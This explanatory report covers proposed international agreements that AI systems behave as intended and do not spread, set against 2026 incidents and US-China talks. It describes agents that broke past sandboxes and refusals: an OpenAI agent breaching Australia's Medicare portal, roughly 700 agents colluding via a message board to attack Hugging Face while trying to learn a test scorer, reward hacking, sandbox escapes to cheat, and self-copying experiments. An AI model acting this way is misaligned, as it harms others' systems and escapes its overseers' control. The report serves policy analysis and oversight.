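# International agreements that AI systems behave as intended and do not spread out of control

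## What a basic agreement on AI would promise

In the most basic international agreement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), each government would promise that AI systems built on its territory behave as intended and do not spread out of control. As of 4 December 2026, no government is known to have made both promises in a legally binding form. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes the existing arrangements as a patchwork of principles, resolutions, summits, regional laws and one framework convention, all of them lacking in scope, membership or enforcement.

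The discussion centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training, so anyone who has the file of weights in effect has the model. A chatbot answers questions, while an AI agent takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as opening files, filling in forms on websites, writing and running code, or handing part of the job to another agent. Most of the worry behind both promises concerns agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that began with a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, warns that an agent's failures can do harm before anyone can intervene.

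### Behaving as intended

The first promise, that AI systems behave as intended, has to specify whose intentions count. Researchers call this property alignment, and Bengio and colleagues note that it can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An agreement could hold a system to its developer's published description, its user's instructions, or the use that a government has declared for it.

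Suppose a woman tells an agent on her laptop to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon before Friday. To find her passport number, the agent searches her private folders and reads some letters and a medical file before it finds a scan of the passport and books the seat. It has followed her literal instructions, since she got the ticket she asked for and never told it to stay out of those folders. Its conduct violates the developer's description if that limits the agent to files the user selects, but matches it if the agent may search the whole device, even though the woman would probably have refused if asked. A government that has cleared the product for booking travel may accept the booking and still object to the agent reading the medical file.

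A workable definition of intended behaviour is behaviour that stays within both what the developer has declared and what the user has authorised. Unlike unspoken wishes, declarations and authorisations leave a record that an outsider can compare with a log of what the agent did.

The definition still has gaps. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them against its user's wishes. Nobody who built or runs the agent intended this, but much of the blame belongs to the attacker. A military agent that breaks into a foreign network on its operator's orders is behaving as intended. The first promise therefore does not cover deliberate misuse, and governments that want to ban it need a separate clause.

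10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which sets out the United Kingdom's proposed Manchester Compact, gives the shortest version of the promise, "AI does what we want". The "we" could mean a customer, a cabinet or humanity. The condition that follows, that people can tell when a system is going wrong and can step in, is more useful because an inspector could at least try to check both parts.

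Checking that a model behaves as intended is difficult. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish these tests from real use. Models also find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for a model than for a car or a drug.

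### Not spreading

Uncontrolled spread means that an AI system acts on other people's computers, copies itself, or is obtained by others, without permission and in a way that can't be reversed. Each of these calls for different precautions.

When an AI agent acts on someone else's machine, the model itself usually stays where it was. Its operator can switch it off, but any damage it did or software it left behind remains. AI agents spread in this way in 2026, when they entered other organisations' computers. In the column *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, law professor Lee takes the incidents that developers described that July as signs that the boundaries people set for AI are becoming difficult to enforce.

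Self-copying is more serious, because shutting down the original would leave the copies running. Bengio and colleagues knew of it only from laboratory experiments. In one study, a model had the opportunity to copy code and weights that the experimenters had presented as its own, and it copied them to new servers. At the time, models could not reliably complete the more routine steps, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. That evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, which is old for this field.

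People can also spread a model by stealing its weights or publishing them. As of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Unlike theft, open release has defenders, because it lets poorer laboratories study a model and adapt it, for instance to minority languages. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI all released models this way in 2025. A developer cannot recall published weights, since copies on private disks survive even if a hosting site deletes its own, and users can strip out the safeguards. A promise to prevent theft would require companies to improve their security, but a promise not to publish weights would close a lawful line of business. Governments that agree on the words "does not spread" may still disagree about whether to restrict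 open release.

### Loss of control and self-improvement

Both promises address the fear of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

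They also disagree about what counts as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date"; a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails would technically qualify. The paper describes a scale devised by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies these risks. The scale runs from deviations (harm too small to have national consequences) through bounded loss of control (severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain) to strict loss of control (which is permanent). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts their affairs badly enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could cause loss of control deliberately by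 releasing highly autonomous systems.

These distinctions matter when drafting a duty to report loss of control. If the duty covered only permanent loss of control, warnings would come too late to be useful, but covering every chatbot that got past a filter would be unworkable. The threshold has to be somewhere in between, and there is no standard definition of it yet.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, would make both promises harder to keep. A developer can describe and test its current model, but if that model builds its successor, and the successor builds the next, people do less and less of the describing and testing. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is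 at an AI tipping point* (2026). He added that his government's advisers were certain that capabilities could outpace oversight, but not that they would.

### An outcome or an effort

A government can promise either an outcome or an effort. If it accepts a duty of result, such as "no system escapes from our territory", any escape is a breach, however careful the government was. Under a duty of care, which lawyers call due diligence, each state must take reasonable steps to prevent harm that arises on its territory and reaches other states. An escape that happens despite those steps is not a breach.

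A duty of result is easier to judge, but at present it is close to impossible for a state to promise one in good faith. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) says that leading scientists in Silicon Valley and Shanghai have no such method either. A state could still accept a duty of result that required the country from which a system escaped to compensate the victims, however careful that country had been. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that some cross-border AI harms could exceed what any single state can compensate.

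A duty to take reasonable care avoids a guarantee that no party could keep. But the word "reasonable" leaves unclear whether parties must test systems before release, protect the weights, maintain a working off switch or promptly warn neighbours. Unless the agreement lists the required measures, each party will judge its own conduct by its existing practices.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already owe something like this duty under the human right to life. The threat need not come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has found that a state had a duty to protect people's lives from a natural disaster. The paper extends this reasoning to an AI system that has escaped human control, and to threats that arise in one state and strike in another. The argument is serious, but it relies on an analogy from disasters and disease to software, and a reluctant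 government could contest every step.

### Political commitment or treaty

A promise can be legally binding or not, regardless of how demanding it is. A political commitment creates no legal duty. Leaders can make one quickly and without their parliaments, and a government that breaks it suffers mainly in reputation. A treaty binds its parties under international law and usually takes effect for a country only after domestic ratification.

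A communiqué can declare that no AI system will ever escape human control, but the declaration isn't legally binding. A treaty is binding, but it can require its parties only to encourage good practice.

The legal form matters most after something has gone wrong. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* explains that a state commits an international wrong only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation that it owes. The general rules on state responsibility, drafted by the United Nations' International Law Commission, govern the consequences of a breach but do not create the obligations, and much about what states owe on AI remains uncertain. A treaty could establish those obligations. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former British minister,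 has called for a treaty on "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence". Sheehan thinks that mutually binding terms with real force are probably out of reach for the United States and China at the moment.

### The steps an agreement can climb

Proposals differ most in how much they ask of a government. The table puts the usual demands in rising order.

| Step | What a government undertakes | How the others could tell |
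|---|---|---|
| Talk | Its officials meet foreign counterparts about AI risks | The meetings take place or they do not |
| Notify | It warns the others of serious incidents through an agreed line of contact, an incident channel | Only if news of an incident gets out another way |
| Disclose | It shares what developers know about their models' abilities, faults and safeguards | They compare the disclosures with how the models behave |
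| Allow outside testing | It lets independent or foreign experts evaluate the models | The testers report what they find |
| Restrict | It forbids certain models or uses, or training above a set size | They inspect data centres, chips and company records |
| Halt | It stops work on the most capable models | The same inspections, plus a search for hidden sites |

The less demanding steps have the widest support. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) endorses a list from Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution: official channels, non-binding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about misuse and incidents. Lee expects comprehensive global rules to take years and suggests emergency mechanisms may be the minimum common ground.

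Disclosure and testing carry a risk, because a method for finding a dangerous capability can also show how to build it. Sheehan proposes weighing how much each exchange would improve safety against how much it would improve capability. He thinks a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

Restricting and halting depend on verification, which is how one party checks that another keeps its promise. A common measure for restrictions is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data, but they grant that the parallel is incomplete. Satellites can detect missile silos and large data centres, but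 they can't show what is running inside a data centre. Copies of a model's weights are also hard to track because they fit on a few disks.

Countries also do not have to move at the same pace. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each government restrains its own developers because that serves its own security, whatever the other side does. Talks then need only let each side judge whether the other understands the risks. Without that knowledge, he argues, each will assume that the other has dropped safety altogether to win the race.

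### Why the promises look easy

No government wants an AI system to run out of control, whether the system is its own or someone else's. Countries that disagree about censorship, privacy or weapons can all prefer software that follows its operator's instructions and does not spread beyond where its operator put it, so negotiations on this subject would start with more agreement than most in AI policy.

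Consensus weakens when keeping the promise requires sacrifices. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion article, lists some reasons. Some politicians suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that protect their dominance. The US government fears that binding limits would hold back American firms while China advances, and China has its own reasons to resist rules that others have shaped. Incentives are also imbalanced, because a country that slows down for safety bears most of the burden itself, while part of the damage from an escaped system would fall on other countries.

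Private companies complicate an agreement because the governments that would sign it mostly do not build the systems. Under the rules that Mondaq summarises, a state answers for its own organs, for bodies that exercise governmental authority and, in some circumstances, for private actors working on its behalf. A company whose agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network by mistake is ordinarily none of these. The hospital's government can complain only that the other state failed to supervise the company, and only if that state had a duty to do so. This pushes any agreement towards a duty of care, and it makes the international promise about as strong as the domestic law each government can use to make its companies comply. The company also sees the fault first, and a government with no power to demand a report may hear of it late or never. A further problem is that a firm can train a model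 in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell it in a third. Companies also depend on governments, because developers, as Bengio and colleagues note, lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* concludes that governing AI is the business of all states and cannot be left to companies.

Any agreement of this kind, from a summit declaration to a full treaty, has to settle what the parties promise, whom the promise binds, how a breach would be detected, and what follows one. For example, two governments might each promise that no AI agent from their territory will enter computers in the other's without permission. The promise is clear, but it binds the two states, so each would need a law that binds its companies. A victim might notice an intrusion but could seldom trace it to a particular model without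 logs from the developer, which is in the other country. If the parties have not agreed on a consequence, a breach may lead to nothing more than a telephone call between the governments.

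## AI agents that entered other organisations' computers in 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered an Australian government website without permission and opened files that were not public. Nobody at OpenAI had told it to do this. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. If two governments agreed to keep their agents out of each other's computers, the agreement would prohibit something very similar. In July a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also had incidents.

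### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was using the agent in internal training and testing, without the safeguards of its public products. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what the agent did next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where researchers normally look up aggregate figures.

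The agent found a way round the portal's refusal of some of its requests. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Once inside, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

The harm seems to have been slight. The portal held aggregate statistics, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Accounts differ on whether the agent accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that would let an intruder return. OpenAI's notice to the Australian authorities reported no evidence that it had, but Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the agent consulted. The number of affected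 sites is also unclear. When the government announced the breach, Marles said that contacts with three other government sites appeared to have been "entirely normal". Two weeks later, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI had confirmed its agents accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public.

This was a breach of intended behaviour as defined here, even though the task was legitimate. OpenAI had authorised research, but it later acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend". The incident also counts as uncontrolled spread because the agent acted on someone else's computer, but it was the mildest kind, since the model stayed on OpenAI's machines and nothing suggests that the agent left a way back in.

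### Eighty-three days

Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it only after the Hugging Face attack, when the company reviewed billions of earlier training and test runs. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tips from the public about security flaws. The table gives the sequence in Australian time.

| Event | Date | Days since the intrusion |
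|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 am | Just under 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | 84 |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 pm | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
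| Albanese announces it | 24 September | 97 |

Many accounts date the intrusion to 18 June because that was the date in the United States when it happened. Counting from then to the email's date in Australia gives 84 days, but the actual time between the intrusion and the email was just under 83 days.

For the first 54 of those days, as far as anyone has shown, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. A duty to report could have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first would require a duty to monitor agents while they run, or at least to check the records soon afterwards. Checking late is expensive. Information Age reports that by early October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review, which used AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data.

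Several domestic rules set reporting deadlines shorter than 29 days. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, gives the organisations it covers 24 hours to give first notice of a significant incident and 72 hours to submit a full report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its accompanying code of practice sets a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach.

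None of these rules clearly covers the Medicare case. The British bill puts the duty on operators of services such as hospitals, energy networks and data centres, so it would bind the owner of a hacked system, not the developer of the agent that hacked it. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their own developers, and reading file names on a statistics server falls well short of that definition. The European rules cover models on the European market, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. Companies would also report to authorities in the jurisdiction that made the rule, so they could comply fully without informing the Australian government.

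Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying that the company's response "was not good enough". He said the delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone and, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, because its staff had treated the matter as a technical one to settle with technical counterparts. The portal stayed online and vulnerable during the delay, though neither reason is absurd, since early reports of security incidents are often wrong.

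Kwon said OpenAI would now notify victims even when it had only partial information, and had already told the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI chose to report it by email, and Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise. A less forthcoming company, or one in a country that discouraged such disclosures, could have stayed silent at little risk.

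The Australian side was slow as well. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and the country's AI Safety Institute were first told nine days after the email. Staff at Services Australia had meanwhile rated the incident as low in impact. In the tabled messages, the agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. A government that has just found a weakness in its own systems may prefer silence too, so an international duty to notify would need to specify which office receives the warning and who else must be told.

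### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack grew out of a test of how well several OpenAI models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of hidden data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer that limits what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in the spring. On 12 May an agent left a note where other agents could find it, and on 26 May one reached the internet without OpenAI's permission. By early July the agents' activity had brought down a shared system. OpenAI's security team repaired it, and the repair happened to erase the agents' messages. Testing then resumed, and within days the agents had a new message board.

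METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated the agents' conduct at OpenAI's request. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Over several days, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained limited private data.

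Accounts differ somewhat on why the agents broke in. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who had read or processed far more of the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had already found a shortcut to the hidden data, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. In neither account did the agents want to do damage, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agreement that banned only hostile AI attacks would therefore not cover the largest incident of the year.

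Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, after agents had attacked the company's own networks, and OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled the login credentials used by OpenAI's agents when OpenAI asked it to do so. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, ten days after the main attack began. This was faster than in the Medicare case, but here the victim had already detected and disclosed the intrusion itself.

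The independent inquiry is the closest thing so far to outside verification of such an incident, but its scope was limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they write that the report discloses any important removals. OpenAI also set the period they examined, which excluded the early warnings in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, and the company's own investigation. So outsiders have examined how the agents behaved, but the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew and when comes mostly from OpenAI.

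### Incidents at other companies

LawAI (2026), an institute that studies AI law, noted in August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the preceding weeks. Information Age reported that agents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had hacked other organisations' websites. Anthropic has also reported cases of agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. It told the Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website.

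Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The Ukrainian outlet calls this the first known case of its kind but mentions it only in passing, so the claim deserves some caution.

The true number of incidents is certainly higher. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents took unintended actions, though these were not necessarily all as serious as the breach in Australia. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. Companies currently decide for themselves what to look for and what to publish,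 which makes them hard to compare because the one that searches hardest will report the most.

### Human error and the agents' own conduct

Any rule about these incidents has to settle how much of the blame lies with people. In the Hugging Face case, people bear much of it. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections on its public products, and without its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning. The company estimates that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Many of the tasks were also badly chosen. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the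 tasks that agents discussed on the board.

These mistakes created the opportunity, but nobody instructed the agents to contact each other or to attack another company. The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. Others found the same message board and declined to take part. The setting was much the same for all of them, so poor configuration can't be the whole explanation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

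The line is harder to draw at earlier stages, because people also trained the models. During one of the training runs behind the main model, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more frequent, and OpenAI acknowledges that the training then reinforced them. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often the model tried to compromise infrastructure. It found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This can be read as evidence that ordinary precautions work, but it is also a reason to worry about any copy of such a model that runs without them, for instance after a theft.

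If an agent is told to attack a practice target and someone mistakenly connects it to a real one, human error explains most of the breach, since the agent may be following its instructions. Human error seems to explain less of the Medicare breach. The agent was supposed to use the internet, its task had nothing to do with hacking, and it broke into the portal after the portal had refused its requests. People still contributed, because OpenAI ran the agent without its usual safeguards and the ageing portal had a security flaw.

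The distinction has legal consequences because the law can hold people, companies and states responsible, but so far not AI models. A prosecutor may struggle to prove that any person intended the Medicare breach, and Australia is still considering whether the breach violated its laws. It would be much easier to prove that someone failed to take a reasonable precaution.

### What international law already requires

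A week before Albanese made the breach public, the international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology company leaders' warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Hongju Koh was once the US State Department's chief lawyer. The Medicare case came too late for their article, but it is a fair test of how far existing law goes and how much such an effort would still need to do.

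To hold the United States responsible, Australia would first have to show that OpenAI's act counts as an act of the American state, which it almost certainly does not. The law-firm article *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility* explains that international law generally requires evidence that a state sufficiently directed or controlled the conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it still declined to treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because it had no proof that the United States had effective control over the operations in question. Nothing suggests that the US government directed the research query about skin medicines in Victoria.

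Australia could instead complain that the United States failed to prevent the intrusion. The main precedent is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors.

The ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known of the minefield and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid the mines. The court also stated a general rule that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

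The Corfu Channel rule applies only if a state "knowingly" allows its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's. If the US government first heard of the breach when the Australian government did, the rule gives Australia little basis for a claim.

A related rule, the no-harm principle, requires states to prevent significant harm across borders even when the activity causing it is lawful. It fits cases involving private companies better. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that damaged land in Washington state. OpenAI's testing was also a lawful business activity with effects abroad. But the harm must be significant, and Australia's deputy prime minister had called this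 harm relatively minor. The case would be stronger if an agent had shut down a hospital's network.

Both rules require due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding study by legal experts, applies that duty to computer networks. International lawyers still disagree about whether the old precedents establish a general duty that automatically covers every kind of activity, or whether states must first accept the duty in each field.

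Even if the duty applies, someone must still decide what reasonable care was. Recent climate cases offer some guidance. According to a post from Columbia Law School, the International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said courts should judge due diligence objectively, so a state can't simply set its own standard. The relevant factors include the available scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, and the risk of harm.

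The first factor favours the United States because of the date of the breach. In June the public did not yet know of the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's breaches, so the US government could plausibly say that it had no particular reason to expect an agent to break into a foreign portal. It could not say this about a similar breach in December. The second factor helps Australia less, because there is no agreed international standard for how a government should supervise the testing of AI agents. A court would have to build one from company practice and a few domestic laws, and company practice in June was poor.

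A duty to notify is no easier to establish. Albania was found at fault in 1949 partly because it had failed to warn of a danger, but it knew of that danger. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm would require a state to notify others of an emergency without delay. However, the articles are not a treaty and cover only activities with physical consequences, and reading a file would hardly count as an emergency. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September does not include Australia.

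Governments closed a similar gap after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. By that September, states had adopted a convention that obliges its parties to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. Detectors abroad can pick up radiation even if the responsible government stays silent, but the intrusion in Australia triggered no alarm. A similar convention for AI would therefore have to require companies to look for incidents and report them to their own governments.

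## The US-China understandings on human control of weapons, 2024 and 2026

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, but neither government has promised the other to prevent intrusions like those at Medicare and Hugging Face. Their leaders' agreements on human control concern weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions more generally. American officials had begun with the broader aim of discussing AI that escapes human control altogether.

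### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi first took up the subject at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI safety. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line between the two capitals. The leaders settled no details. Lau noted in *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring* that the two countries did not share a definition of military AI systems. Guangyu Qiao-Franco, a political scientist interviewed by Lau, doubted that they could go beyond what they had already accepted internationally. In 2019 both countries, along with 96 others, had accepted non-binding guidelines that keep humans responsible for the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

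The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that American officials wanted to compare how each country defined "risk" and "safety" and expected no joint statement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gave the Chinese foreign ministry's agenda as technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern".

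The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side's published list includes a defence ministry. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans argued that AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy, and complained of misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China).

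Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China.

Chinese accounts of the meeting are warmer. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from the state broadcaster's English service, describes an "in-depth, professional and constructive" exchange on AI's risks, governance and economic benefits. China asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules, which the American statement did not mention, and set out its "solemn position" on American restrictions. Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation* in the state-owned China Daily, present the meeting as a new platform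 for the two countries to learn from each other's rules. They quote Sourabh Gupta, an analyst in Washington, who thought the constructive spirit was genuine because the two governments had opened a channel they would need for a long time.

The Chinese side saw export controls on chips as part of the subject of AI dialogue. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether either government is sincere about that dialogue. From Beijing's perspective, the United States was inviting China to discuss limits on AI while already imposing some.

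The American and Chinese accounts agree that China objected to the export controls, but differ over whether loss of control was seriously considered. CGTN does not specify which risks were discussed, so the claim that Chinese officials dismissed this risk rests mainly on four unnamed attendees cited by the newspaper.

### Explanations for the Chinese response

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two reasons. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They were also less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would soon arrive and matter enormously. Chinese companies were concentrating on putting AI into factories, robots and other products, so a model slipping out of its makers' control seemed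 "a bit abstract" to them. This view was also diplomatically useful, because if only American companies were racing towards AGI, Beijing could argue that the danger was Washington's responsibility.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He told the newspaper that Chinese developers follow American work closely and trail the United States because they lack computing power, not as a strategic choice. If he is right, the Chinese may have called runaway AI theoretical partly as a negotiating position.

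Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Announcements before the talks partly support this, since the American official Han quoted spoke of technical risks, while the Chinese agenda left room for anything else either government cared about.

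Sullivan's account fits best with what happened later. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking, alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) cites an American press report that loss of control of frontier models was one of three topics being considered for new talks. That September Xi told Trump at the White House that AI development must always stay "under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*. Trump, who had called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax", wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

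In 2024 Chinese officials probably considered loss of control a distant problem, but they had certainly heard of it. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from an American national laboratory, notes that a Chinese government expert committee listed "controllable" among its principles for AI in 2019. If officials sincerely thought the danger remote, we would expect them to change their minds as models improved, although a negotiating position can change too.

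### The Lima statement

Officials had described Geneva as the first of several meetings. No others followed, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). The next result came when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office.

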